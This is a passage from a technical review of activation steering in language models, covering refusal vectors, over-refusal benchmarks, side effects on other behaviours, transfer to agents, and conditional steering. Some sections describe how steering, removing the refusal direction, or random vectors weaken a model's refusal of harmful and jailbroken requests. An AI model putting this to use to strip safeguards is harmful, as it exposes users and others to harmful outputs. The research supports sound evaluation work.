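| Harmless prompts | No steering | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 6 | Median switching strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | 46% | 93–97% | 99–100% | 100% | 1 |
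| XSTest | 16% | 41–56% | 85–98% | 99–100% | 3 |
| Alpaca | 1% | 1–5% | 16–56% | 83–99% | 4 or 5 |

Setting α = 2 makes the model refuse nearly every OR-Bench prompt but has almost no effect on Alpaca prompts, so a developer who tested it on only one of these datasets would misjudge its effect. Prompts that look dangerous probably start with a higher refusal score, as in the earlier invented example, so they need less steering to cross the threshold.

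No strength in the table works cleanly on all three sets. With the vector from the WildGuardMix dataset, the model refused 56% of Alpaca prompts at α = 4. At α = 6 it refused 99%, but 39% of its responses degenerated into repetition. Increasing the strength can also make the model stop refusing some prompts. With the vector from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, refusal of Alpaca prompts fell from 89% at α = 6 to 73% at α = 8, where more than a third of the responses degenerated.

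### Prompts that move the wrong way

In the examples so far, steering moved the model toward refusal on every prompt, and the prompts differed only in how far the model had to move. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that steering moves the model in the opposite of the intended direction on many prompts. They used the method of Panickssery and colleagues to steer Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, and examined the results for each question as well as the averages.

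For each question they computed m, the log probability of the answer that shows the behaviour minus that of the other answer, which is also how Kelkar and colleagues scored sycophancy. The model prefers the answer that shows the behaviour when m is positive. Tan and colleagues measured m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. They call the slope of this line steerability. If the line fits well, it also gives the switching point:

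m = m₀ + sα, so the answer switches at α = −m₀ / s

Here m₀ is the value without steering and s is the slope. A question with m₀ = −1.6 and s = 2 switches at α = 0.8, and one with m₀ = −2.4 and s = 1 switches at α = 2.4. Two questions can therefore switch at different points because their starting values or their slopes differ. A third question with m₀ = −1 and s = −0.5 never switches as α rises, because steering pushes it further from the behaviour. The average slope of the three is still positive, at about 0.83, so the average alone would make the vector look successful.

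Slopes varied widely between questions for every behaviour that Tan and colleagues tested. In several datasets, nearly half the questions had a negative slope. Most slopes for corrigibility lay near a single value, while those for myopic reward formed two clusters. In some datasets with two clusters, one cluster had negative slopes. Panickssery and colleagues had reported that their vectors raised the average for both behaviours, but an average can't show whether the slopes form one cluster or two.

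Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the answer showing the behaviour was labelled "A", and others when it was labelled "B". On yes-or-no questions, it often mattered which word expressed the behaviour. The researchers had balanced the letters and words when they built the vectors, so a simple imbalance in the examples doesn't explain this. Correcting the model's general preference for a letter wouldn't help either, since that changes m₀ but not the slope.

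Free-form answers have no option letters, so this part of the variation shouldn't affect the developer's assistant. But in many datasets the format explained only a small part of the differences between questions, and Tan and colleagues couldn't explain the rest.

### Predicting which vectors will be unreliable

Braun studied this question in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), using 36 of these multiple-choice datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat. Braun measured the size of a steering effect separately from its reliability. A vector with a large average effect can still do nothing, or the opposite of what it should, on many prompts. Two properties of the activations used to build a vector predicted its reliability.

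One is how well the examples agree on a direction. Braun computed the cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector, which is the average of those differences. In an invented case with three pairs, two very different sets of examples produce the same vector:

| | Differences | Average | Cosine similarity with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good agreement | (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 0.95, 0.95, 1 |
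| Poor agreement | (6, 0), (6, 0), (−3, 0) | (3, 0) | 1, 1, −1 |

In the second set, one pair in three points the opposite way. Adding the average vector to a prompt like those in that pair would probably push the model away from the behaviour, and this can't be seen from the vector alone.

The other property is how well the two groups of examples separate along the steering direction. A standard measure is the discriminability index:

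d′ = distance between the two averages / standard deviation within the groups

Suppose the average activations for examples with and without the behaviour are 3 apart along the direction. If the standard deviation within each group is 1, then d′, the gap divided by the standard deviation, is 3 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 6, d′ is 0.5, and many examples without the behaviour lie further along the direction than examples with it.

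Bas and Novak, in contrast, found no relationship between separation and steering success across their 50 behaviours. They scored free-form text while Braun scored multiple-choice answers, and the two probably measured separation differently. A developer can compute both of Braun's measures before steering anything, so they are an easy first check, but they describe a whole dataset and don't show which individual prompts will go wrong.

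Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The thesis also compares vectors built from prompts worded in seven different ways. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one wording tended to be hard with the others. Tan and colleagues likewise found that the same datasets tended to steer well or badly in both of their models. The difficulty therefore seems to come from the behaviour or its dataset rather than the wording. But poor agreement could also arise if a dataset mixes several behaviours under one label. Each behaviour might then follow its own straight line, and sorting the examples better would solve the problem.

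### How much the examples matter

Bodin and colleagues built each of their seven vectors from 128 requests with refusals and 128 with helpful answers, so the vectors differed only in where the examples came from. Their summary score is the share of prompts that switch between refusal and compliance at some tested strength without the text degenerating, averaged over steering toward refusal and away from it. On Tülu-3-8B, the scores ranged from 0.730 for the vector built from the Do-Not-Answer dataset to 0.990 for the one built from WildGuardMix.

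Nearly all of this spread comes from steering away from refusal. All seven vectors could switch at least 99% of the harmless prompts to refusal at some strength. A developer who wants more caution could therefore use almost any of these datasets, but the developer in the running example wants less refusal, so her choice of dataset matters much more.

The score also overstates how well the vectors would work for her, because it uses the best strength for each prompt. She would get the full benefit only by choosing α separately for each input, which some methods attempt. With a single α for every prompt, she gets the uneven results in the table of harmless prompts.

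The main proposal in *Genesis Steering* is to build vectors from the data used to fine-tune the model. The three datasets from Tülu's own fine-tuning had an average score of 0.957, compared with 0.891 for the other four. Three details weaken the case for the proposal:

- Llama 3.1 8B Instruct isn't known to have trained on any of the seven datasets, but it showed a larger gap between the same two groups (0.911 against 0.821). The three datasets may simply contain better examples.
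- Most of the gap on Tülu comes from Do-Not-Answer. Without it, the other three outside datasets average 0.945.
- One of the three vectors, from a dataset called CoCoNot, used helpful answers from outside Tülu's fine-tuning data. When the researchers took both kinds of example from that data, the score fell from 0.924 to 0.658.

Vectors made from the refusal examples that Panickssery and colleagues had used were much worse. They switched 32% or 68% of harmless prompts to refusal, depending on which tokens the researchers read activations from, while a random vector switched 25%. One of the examples is a question about the model's dream job. In the refusal, the model explains that an AI system has no career plans, and in the other answer it describes becoming a conductor. The answers differ more in whether the model speaks as a person than in whether it withholds help. The comparison with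 the other seven vectors isn't quite fair, though, because those came from activations at the end of the prompt and these came from activations during the answer.

An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows how an unbalanced set of examples can weaken a vector. When Bodin and colleagues drew examples at random from all the datasets together, the vectors switched the model from answering to refusing on about 98% of harmless prompts. They then chose examples with a formula meant to detect text the model had trained on. This gave them refusals mainly from some datasets and helpful answers mainly from others. CoCoNot supplied 41 refusals but only 5 helpful answers, while WildJailbreak supplied 29 refusals and 74 helpful answers. The resulting vector partly represented the difference between datasets, and it switched only 69% of the prompts. The developer would make the same mistake if she took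 her refusals from security logs and her helpful answers from a general chat collection.

### Errors in the examples

Examples can also be wrong, especially if a program collects and labels them. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted the data for six behaviours, including corrigibility and power-seeking. They used three models with 3 or 7 billion parameters and built each vector from 800 pairs. In most cases steering still worked well when 10% to 20% of the pairs were bad. Larger shares could do a lot of damage, and the effect depended heavily on the type of error.

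Replacing pairs with strings of random characters did little harm, even in large amounts. Swapping the labels of a pair, so that the example with the behaviour counts as the one without it, was worse. A short calculation explains why. If v is the vector from clean data and a share p of randomly chosen pairs has swapped labels, the average becomes

(1 − p)v + p(−v) = (1 − 2p)v

Swapping 20% of the labels leaves the vector pointing the same way but shortens it to 60% of its original length, and swapping 40% shortens it to 20%. Anderson and colleagues did find that swapping mainly shortened the vector and changed its direction much less. They had chosen α on clean data and kept it fixed, so much of the damage they measured came from steering too weakly. A developer who tuned α on the corrupted vector would recover most of the effect, with an α about 1.7 times as high in the 20% case.

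Tuning α doesn't help when the bad pairs all represent one other behaviour. If that behaviour has the vector u, the average becomes (1 − p)v + pu. For example, if v is (3, 0), u is (0, 3) and p is 30%, the average is (2.1, 0.9), and raising α strengthens both behaviours together. In the experiments, this corruption turned the vector toward the second behaviour and made the models show more of it. It harmed steering toward the intended behaviour most when the two vectors pointed in roughly opposite directions. When they were similar, the extra examples sometimes improved steering.

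Replacing the ordinary average with one that gives less weight to examples far from the centre undid much of the damage. This method worked least well when the two behaviours had similar vectors, because the good and bad examples then overlapped. Several other averages designed to resist errors didn't help.

These results come from six behaviours that Anderson and colleagues chose because steering affected them strongly. Their main measure was an average over multiple-choice questions, and other measures, including ratings by a language model, gave mostly similar results. A vector that did well on average could still have shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on more individual prompts.

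### From chat to agents

A vector also has to work in conversations unlike those used to build it. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction, in the system prompt or the user's message, that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors built without the instruction usually still worked, though somewhat less well on average, and they failed for some behaviours. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the instruction. This is a problem for developers, who mostly want to use steering to produce behaviour the model wouldn't otherwise show.

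A larger change comes when the developer tunes α in chat and then deploys her assistant as an agent that uses tools. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, gave models about 200 requests both in ordinary chat and inside a ReAct scaffold, a program in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. For chat and for the scaffold, Pinto tried a range of strengths, fitted an S-curve and found its midpoint, the strength that produces half of the full effect. The next table gives the midpoints for steering toward refusal.

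| Model | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as an agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | +21% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | −1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | −37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | −38% |

The difference for the smaller Qwen model is within the margin of error. Pinto excluded a fifth model, OLMo 2 7B, because its output as an agent became incoherent before it reached the fitted midpoint.

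At α = 25, Qwen 2.5 7B shows less than half of the full effect in chat and more than half as an agent. Its maximum effect is about the same in both settings, so the gap shrinks again at high strengths. A comparison at a single strength can therefore mislead, since this model's effect as an agent ranged from 0.8 to 10 times its effect in chat, depending on α. An earlier study by Pinto classified each model as amplifying or weakening steering in agents, based on one strength per model. In the new data, all five cases that Pinto checked showed amplification at some strengths and weakening at others.

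Activation length alone can't explain the results. Activations were 9% to 14% shorter in the agent setting in all the cases Pinto measured, which makes the same vector larger relative to them. That should make steering stronger in agents every time, but Llama needed a higher α there.

Pinto measured whole curves on the same requests, which is clearly better than comparing a single strength. The shifts in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma are large and well outside the margin of error. The claim that models shift in different directions is weaker because it depends on Llama alone. When Pinto left out the highest strengths, where steering is less trustworthy, the margin of error for Llama's shift included zero.

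The cause of the shifts is also uncertain. The chat system prompt included an instruction that favoured compliance, and the agent system prompt didn't. This difference alone could make refusal harder to induce in chat, as happened with Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma. But it can't explain everything, because agents also needed less strength when Pinto steered two models away from refusal, even though the instruction should have made that easier in chat. Pinto planned an experiment that would change only the scaffold's format but never ran it. The dummy tools returned fixed outputs, so the results may not hold for an agent that reads real files or search results.

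An automated AI system designed and ran most of the experiments, while Pinto chose the questions and reviewed the work. The paper reports that some of its predictions failed. For example, Pinto's formula predicted that Gemma would need a higher α as an agent than in chat, but it needed a much lower one. The developer therefore has no reliable way to convert a chat setting into an agent setting, and would have to measure the curve again with her own tools and prompts.

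## Side effects on other behaviours, abilities and safety

Suppose the developer has measured the curve with her own tools and found a strength at which her assistant answers questions about attachments. The same vector changes the activations for every other request, so it could also make the assistant wordier, more flattering, worse at arithmetic or easier to trick. Most steering studies measure only fluency and a few benchmark scores. Several groups have tested more widely and found that a setting can pass those checks and still make a model less safe.

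### Sixty-seven behaviours in three models

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B toward one behaviour at a time and measured how 67 behaviours changed. These included general habits, such as giving examples and asking clarifying questions, and behaviours specific to coding, tutoring, customer support and safety, including how strictly the model refuses borderline requests.

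The researchers computed each steering vector as a difference in means over about 50 pairs of prompts and tested it on 96 others, divided into six sets of 16: ambiguous requests, coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset customers, creative writing, and requests that are harmful or only appear to be. One example from the last set resembles questions the developer's users ask. In it, a security tester with a client's permission asks how a common attack on logins works.

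For each vector, the researchers found the widest range of strengths, toward the behaviour and away from it, at which perplexity rose by at most 20% and the text didn't become too repetitive. They sampled four responses to each prompt at each of five evenly spaced strengths within that range, for a total of about 128,000 responses per model. Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, rated every response on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

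To measure how steering toward one behaviour changes another, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to each prompt's ratings:

slope = sum of (α − mean α) × rating ÷ sum of (α − mean α)²

They averaged the slopes over all prompts and multiplied the result by the width of the range. This gives the total change in rating from the lowest strength to the highest. An invented example with two prompts and one rating at each strength shows the calculation:

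| | α = −2 | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.11 |
| Prompt 2 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | −0.01 |

The average slope is 0.05 and the range is 4 units wide, so the side effect is 0.20 points. As with steerability, scores on some prompts may move in the opposite direction to the average.

In the real data, 47 to 52 vectors per model reliably changed their target behaviour. Ong and colleagues paired each of these vectors with each of the other 66 behaviours and found a statistically significant side effect in 33% of the pairs in Gemma 3 4B, 49% in Gemma 3 12B and 50% in Qwen. On average, each vector therefore changed 22 to 33 behaviours besides its target. The median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points.

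That is 7% or 8% of a scale that spans three points, and the typical effect is probably smaller for two reasons. The median excludes effects too small to detect, which in this experiment means those below about 0.1. It also covers the full range from steering away to steering toward, so a developer who steers in only one direction would see roughly half the effect. But in the two larger models, the strongest tenth of the significant effects exceeded 0.76 points.

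The ratings are consistent but only partly confirmed. A second judge from another model family ranked a subset of the responses in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93). But when one of the paper's authors rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the two sets of ratings agreed closely enough to meet the team's target for only four behaviours.

### One pattern behind most of the effects

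Most of the variation in side effects comes from answers becoming more elaborate or more terse. If a is how much more elaborate a vector makes the answers, and b is how much a behaviour increases as answers become more elaborate, the predicted side effect is a × b. For example, a vector with a = 1 would raise a behaviour with b = 0.9 by 0.9 points, and a vector with a = −1 would lower it by the same amount. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward initiative raised the use of examples by 0.91 points, while steering toward minimal answers lowered it by 0.92.

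Ong and colleagues found a pattern that explains about 64% of the variance in side effects in all three models. Initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching increase while punchiness and brevity decrease, or the reverse happens.

It is unlikely that the judge created this pattern by giving long answers higher ratings for many behaviours at once. In unsteered responses, the strongest common pattern in the ratings explained only 9% to 10% of the variance, so the ratings don't naturally rise and fall together. The pattern in the steered data was also at least as strong after the researchers corrected the ratings for response length.

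The pattern accounts for most of the variance because the largest side effects mostly follow it, but about half of the individual side effects depend more on something else. Safety-related behaviours had little to do with elaboration in the Gemma models but followed it closely in Qwen. Developers who steer Qwen toward shorter answers therefore have a particular reason to retest its refusals.

The size of a side effect depends more on which behaviour is affected than on which vector is used. The affected behaviour explained 34% to 49% of the variance in the size of side effects, and the vector explained 5% to 15%. Some behaviours therefore seem easy to disturb, whatever the developer is trying to change.

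### Why similar vectors don't have similar effects

The results of Ong and colleagues give little support to using cosine similarity to predict whether a steering vector will affect other behaviours. Researchers often compare a new vector with one for a behaviour they want to protect, and expect the new vector not to change that behaviour if the similarity is near zero.

The side effects between two behaviours can have opposite signs, depending on which behaviour is steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. When the researchers repeatedly split the prompts into random halves, 95% to 100% of these opposite-sign pairs kept both signs in both halves.

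Cosine similarity is the same in either order, so it gives a single prediction for both effects, which must be wrong for at least one of them. To see how this can happen, suppose that the first entry of an activation determines how thorough an answer is and the second determines how much uncertainty it discloses.

| Vector added | Change in thoroughness | Change in disclosed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
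| Thoroughness vector, (2, 1) | +2 | +1 |
| Uncertainty vector, (−1, 2) | −1 | +2 |

Each vector mainly raises its own behaviour, and the two are perpendicular because their dot product is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. The similarity check would therefore show no overlap, yet each vector also changes the other behaviour, one raising it and the other lowering it. This is possible because the vector that produces a behaviour needn't point along the axis on which the model registers that behaviour.

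Plain cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects for behaviours left out of the fit, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%. The check did worst on refusal, the behaviour for which the security developer would most need it. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction had a weak negative correlation with its measured effect on refusal in all three models (−0.22 to −0.11). None of these correlations differed clearly from zero, but the data rule out the moderate positive correlation that a useful safety check would need.

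### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that treats the vector and the affected behaviour differently. It has two parts, and both learn only from unsteered responses (1,288 to 2,039 per model):

1. A linear probe for each behaviour, rⱼ, which estimates the judge's rating from the activation at a later layer.
2. A matrix W, which estimates the activation at that later layer from the activation at the steered layer, four or five layers earlier.

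To forecast how vector vᵢ will change behaviour j, they carry the vector forward with the matrix and measure how much of the result lies along the probe:

forecast = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

A positive number means the behaviour should increase. Swapping the two behaviours changes the calculation, so the two predicted effects can have opposite signs. The forecast also covers behaviours that nobody has managed to steer, because it needs only a probe for them.

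The researchers took the 10% of pairs with the largest forecast effects and checked whether the measured effects went in the forecast direction. They did for 68% of these pairs in Gemma 3 4B, 78% in Gemma 3 12B and 71% in Qwen. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

Cosine similarity did nearly as well on the pairs it flagged, with 66%, 75% and 67%, and the differences are within the margin of error. It does this well despite its built-in flaw because about four in five of the mutual effects have the same sign. The forecast has a clearer advantage in ranking all the side effects of a new vector. Its rankings correlated with the measured ones at 0.35 to 0.39 on average, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity.

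However, the forecast flagged only 18% to 23% of the largest measured effects, though it correctly predicted the direction of 90% to 97% of those it caught. A developer could use it to decide what to test first, but a behaviour it doesn't flag could still change a lot.

### What stronger refusal costs

Ong and colleagues kept every vector within a range where the text stayed intact. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested higher settings in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, where they steered Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini to refuse more.

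The researchers steered with a single sparse autoencoder feature instead of a difference-in-means vector. To find it, they recorded which of the autoencoder's 24,576 features were active while Phi-3 refused one dangerous request. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. They then increased the activations of candidates from this group and counted refusals on 250 prompts from the WildGuard dataset. Feature 22373 had the strongest and most consistent effect.

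O'Brien and colleagues clamped this feature, meaning they set it to the same value for every token, whatever it would otherwise have been. In their first trials, responses usually began to change only above a value of 10. They chose 10 as a balanced setting and 12 for uses where safety matters most. All figures in the table are percentages.

| | Harmful prompts refused (WildGuard) | Harmless prompts refused (WildGuard) | Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
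|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 21.6 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Feature at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 45.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

Raising the feature to 10 made Phi-3 refuse 32 more harmful prompts in every hundred, but also 35 more harmless ones, and lowered its accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The trade-off was much worse between 10 and 12. Refusal of harmful prompts rose by only 5 points, while over-refusal on the same dataset rose by 28 points and accuracy on arithmetic problems halved. This fits the theoretical result that the loss grows faster than the steering strength while the benefit levels off.

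Steering evidently damaged abilities in Phi-3 that have no obvious connection to refusal. Over-refusal doesn't explain the lower benchmark scores, because the model didn't refuse a single benchmark question. The autoencoder's imprecision doesn't explain them either, because the researchers added back whatever it had failed to reproduce. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal and general ability are more entangled in the model than people had assumed.

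Arditi and colleagues, in contrast, removed the refusal direction from much larger models and saw hardly any change on the same two benchmarks. Part of the difference may be due to whether steering removes or adds refusal. An arithmetic question gives the model little reason to refuse, so its activations may contain little of the refusal component to remove, whereas clamping a refusal feature to a high value changes the activations at every token. The comparison is loose, because the model, the layer and the method of finding the direction also differed, but it suggests that reducing refusal may harm a model's abilities less than increasing it.

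In the same year, Anthropic published *Evaluating Feature Steering*, a study of feature steering and social bias by Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues describe its conclusion as similar to theirs, that steering can produce the intended behaviour but can also harm overall performance. The Anthropic study also found that a feature's description, which is based on the text that activates it, doesn't reliably predict the effects of steering with it. A label such as "gender bias" is therefore weak evidence of what turning that feature up or down will do.

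### Less over-refusal and weaker defences

The developer wants to reduce over-refusal, which is exactly what Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tried to do. They separate three questions about side effects:

- General ability: does the model stay fluent and keep its scores on MMLU and GSM8K?
- Control: does it still refuse openly harmful requests?
- Robustness: does it still refuse them when they come with a jailbreak?

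The researchers tested five ways of computing a steering vector on four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They computed each vector from 256 training examples. The desired examples were refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, including harmless requests that look dangerous. The unwanted examples were refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous. The researchers included proper refusals among the desired examples to try to make the vectors reduce only mistaken refusals.

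Partial orthogonalisation aims to reduce over-refusal without weakening justified refusal. It computes a vector for each, then uses the directional ablation formula to remove the over-refusal vector's component along the justified-refusal vector. Removing the resulting vector from the activations should then leave the component for justified refusal unchanged, at least at the layer where this is done.

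Steering worked by the usual standards. In Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, a difference-in-means vector raised compliance with harmless but suspicious-looking requests from 68% to 100%. Fluency and benchmark scores didn't fall significantly, except that one method lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 29 points. Refusal rates for openly harmful requests also didn't fall much in most cases, and the largest drop was 10 points.

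Robustness fell by 5 to 30 points on a 100-point scale in all 20 combinations of model and method. The paper's text gives larger percentages because it divides each drop by the unsteered score. Partial orthogonalisation reduced the drop in some models but didn't prevent it.

Goyal and Daumé explain this with a plot of activations from Qwen 2.5 7B, in which harmful requests with a jailbreak lie close to harmless requests. The plot shows only two dimensions at one layer, so it is suggestive rather than conclusive. The idea does fit the simple refusal score used earlier, where a model refuses when the score is more than 4. Suppose steering lowers every score by 2:

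| Request | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but suspicious-looking | 5, refuses | 3, answers |
| Openly harmful | 9, refuses | 7, refuses |
| Harmful with a jailbreak | 5, refuses | 3, answers |

A test with only the first two kinds of request would suggest that steering had fixed over-refusal without side effects. The model still refuses the openly harmful request because that request starts far above the threshold, not because the vector separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength in a similar way, by maximising the gap between compliance with suspicious-looking requests and compliance with openly harmful ones. Including jailbreaks in that step might help, but they warn that it might not protect against new kinds of jailbreak.

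They also conclude that the methods that reduce over-refusal most tend to weaken robustness most. This holds fairly well on test requests like those used to build the vectors. On OR-Bench, a separate over-refusal benchmark, partial orthogonalisation reduced over-refusal the most in both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, but it did not weaken robustness the most in either. The trade-off therefore varies between methods, and the developer could improve it by comparing vectors.

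Goyal and Daumé found a similar result when they steered models to follow a supplied document that contradicted what the models had learned in training. The models followed the document more often and could still answer from memory when they had none, but they also became easier to mislead with irrelevant text. In both experiments, steering strengthened a general tendency (to comply, or to trust the context) that ordinary tests couldn't distinguish from better judgement.

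### Effects across nine areas of safety

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested more combinations of target and side effect. The benchmark's 18 datasets cover nine areas, including refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning and moral and political judgement. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, using two methods that remove a component and three that add a vector.

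They call the unintended changes entanglement and measure it as

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)² over all datasets outside the target area)

If three other scores change by +2, −2 and +10 points, entanglement is √((4 + 4 + 100) / 3) = 6 points. Squaring makes one large change count for more than several small ones. It also removes the sign, so an accidental improvement counts as much as an accidental harm of the same size.

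Entanglement was highest for social behaviour and for moral and political judgement, whatever the target was, at above 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. Entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2% in every case. Removing refusal consistently made models more sycophantic and more likely to build a false friendship with the user, and the worst drop in any social behaviour was 76%. The effect of removing refusal on commonsense morality scores varied by model, from a drop of 26% to almost no change in Qwen 2.5 7B.

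Steering against hallucination had the even less predictable side effect of changing which political opinions the models agreed with. When the steering targeted answers that contradict a supplied text, Gemma agreed more often with left-leaning opinions and Llama with right-leaning ones. Across all set-ups, political shifts ranged from 28% to the left to 25% to the right. A developer steering a model to stay faithful to a text would have no reason to check for such shifts.

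Different vectors for the same target also had different side effects. Siu and colleagues steered Llama with vectors from two methods to stop it inventing facts. One vector also made Llama contradict a supplied text less often, while the other made it do so more often. Side effects therefore depend on both the vector and the model, so a developer who replaces a vector has to test for them again.

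The low figure for reasoning may not contradict the collapse in Phi-3's arithmetic, because Siu and colleagues screened out the most disruptive settings, discarding any that changed the model's next-token probabilities on everyday requests by more than a fixed amount. Without this screen, steering against refusal or hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. They also limited responses to 64 tokens and asked for immediate answers, so the test would have missed damage to longer chains of reasoning.

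The percentages for social behaviour are less precise than they look. Each of these datasets has about 110 prompts, so one changed response moves a score by nearly a point, and the language model that judged the responses agrees only moderately well with humans (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). The refusal results come from removing the component entirely. The researchers left out steering toward refusal because they expected the models to refuse everything. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure the moderate changes in refusal that the security developer has in mind.

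Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible cause, the idea that models store more features than they have dimensions. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, so if a model stores three features in them, at least two must overlap, and steering along one of those also changes the other. The researchers present this as a hypothesis and didn't test it.

### Unrelated and random vectors

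Steering can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests even when the vector is unrelated to refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues report that steering for unrelated traits can make refusal less reliable. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues reported in *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025) that even steering in a random direction can weaken refusal.

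The second finding seems to conflict with a control experiment by Ong and colleagues. Steering with random vectors at 7.5 times the calibrated strength changed ratings by only about 0.007 points, roughly a thirtieth of a typical side effect. A difference in steering strength, measurement or model could explain the conflict.

The control's strength of 7.5 times the usual setting may have been lower than it sounds. Ong and colleagues express strength as a fraction of the average activation length. The usual setting for Gemma 3 4B was 0.02, so 7.5 times that is 0.15, while the ordinary limits for Qwen were between 0.3 and 0.8. It seems likely that the control used Gemma 3 4B, since the confirmation samples the second judge rated came from that model. If so, its random vectors were shorter relative to the activations than the vectors used for normal steering in Qwen. A random vector about as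 long as the activation itself would disturb a model far more.

The measurements also differ in what they can detect. An average rating can stay the same while individual responses move in opposite directions, and rare failures barely change it. If one response in 500 changed from a complete refusal (4) to a complete answer (1), the average would fall by only 0.006. A count of harmful requests that the model answers would include every such case. Ong and colleagues also used borderline requests without jailbreaks, and random steering can't weaken refusal on a request the model would have answered anyway. The control was small, with six measurements and one random seed.

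Some models may be more sensitive to steering than others. In the sycophancy experiments by Kelkar and colleagues, random vectors had little effect on Gemma 2 27B but shifted the scores of Qwen 3 32B considerably. However, the vectors had different strengths in the two models, which could also explain the difference.

Differences in steering strength and measurement seem the likelier explanations, since either could produce the discrepancy even if Gemma isn't unusual. To find out, researchers would have to steer one model with many random vectors at several strengths and record both the average ratings and the number of harmful requests it answers. For now, the control supports Ong and colleagues' claim that the side effects they measured come from the particular vectors, because a random vector didn't reproduce them. It isn't evidence that a random or unrelated vector leaves refusal intact.

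## Methods that steer only when needed or only up to a limit

Many of these side effects arise because a steering vector changes every activation, even on requests the assistant already handled well. The developer could avoid some of these effects by steering only on requests that need it, or by limiting how far steering can move an activation. She could also retrain the model so that steering disturbs it less.

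### Steering when a condition is met

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a test to ordinary steering. Their method, CAST, uses a behaviour vector v, which is an ordinary steering vector for refusal, and a condition vector c, which comes from contrasting two types of prompt, such as harmful and harmless ones. A program scores how closely the activation h lines up with c and adds v only if the score passes a threshold θ:

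h' = h + αv if s(h) > θ, otherwise h' = h

The score s(h) is the cosine similarity between h and its component along c. Suppose c is (1, 0) and h is (3, 4). The component along c is (3, 0), and its similarity with h is 3/5, or 0.6. With θ = 0.5, the program steers this activation but not (1, 4), which scores 0.24. The activation (−3, 4) also scores 0.6, because the score measures how much of an activation lies along c, regardless of which way it points.

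A search over the training prompts determines the layer, the threshold, and whether to steer above or below it. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, the resulting rule was to steer when the score at layer 7 was below 0.048. Harmful prompts evidently lined up less well with the "harmful" condition vector than harmless ones did, so the score is better treated as a classifier's output than as a measure of harm.

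Lee and colleagues built the condition from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and the same number of everyday requests from Alpaca. They tested it on 450 other harmful prompts and 500 other Alpaca requests. The table gives refusal rates for three of their seven models.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
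| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Without the condition, the same behaviour vector increased refusal of everything. Qwen even declined to name two countries that use the euro.

These results are good on both counts, but the harmless prompts were easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. Alpaca requests are far from the point where a model starts to refuse, as the switching points of individual prompts showed. A condition vector that separates requests about crime from requests about cooking may still classify a defender's question about malware as harmful.

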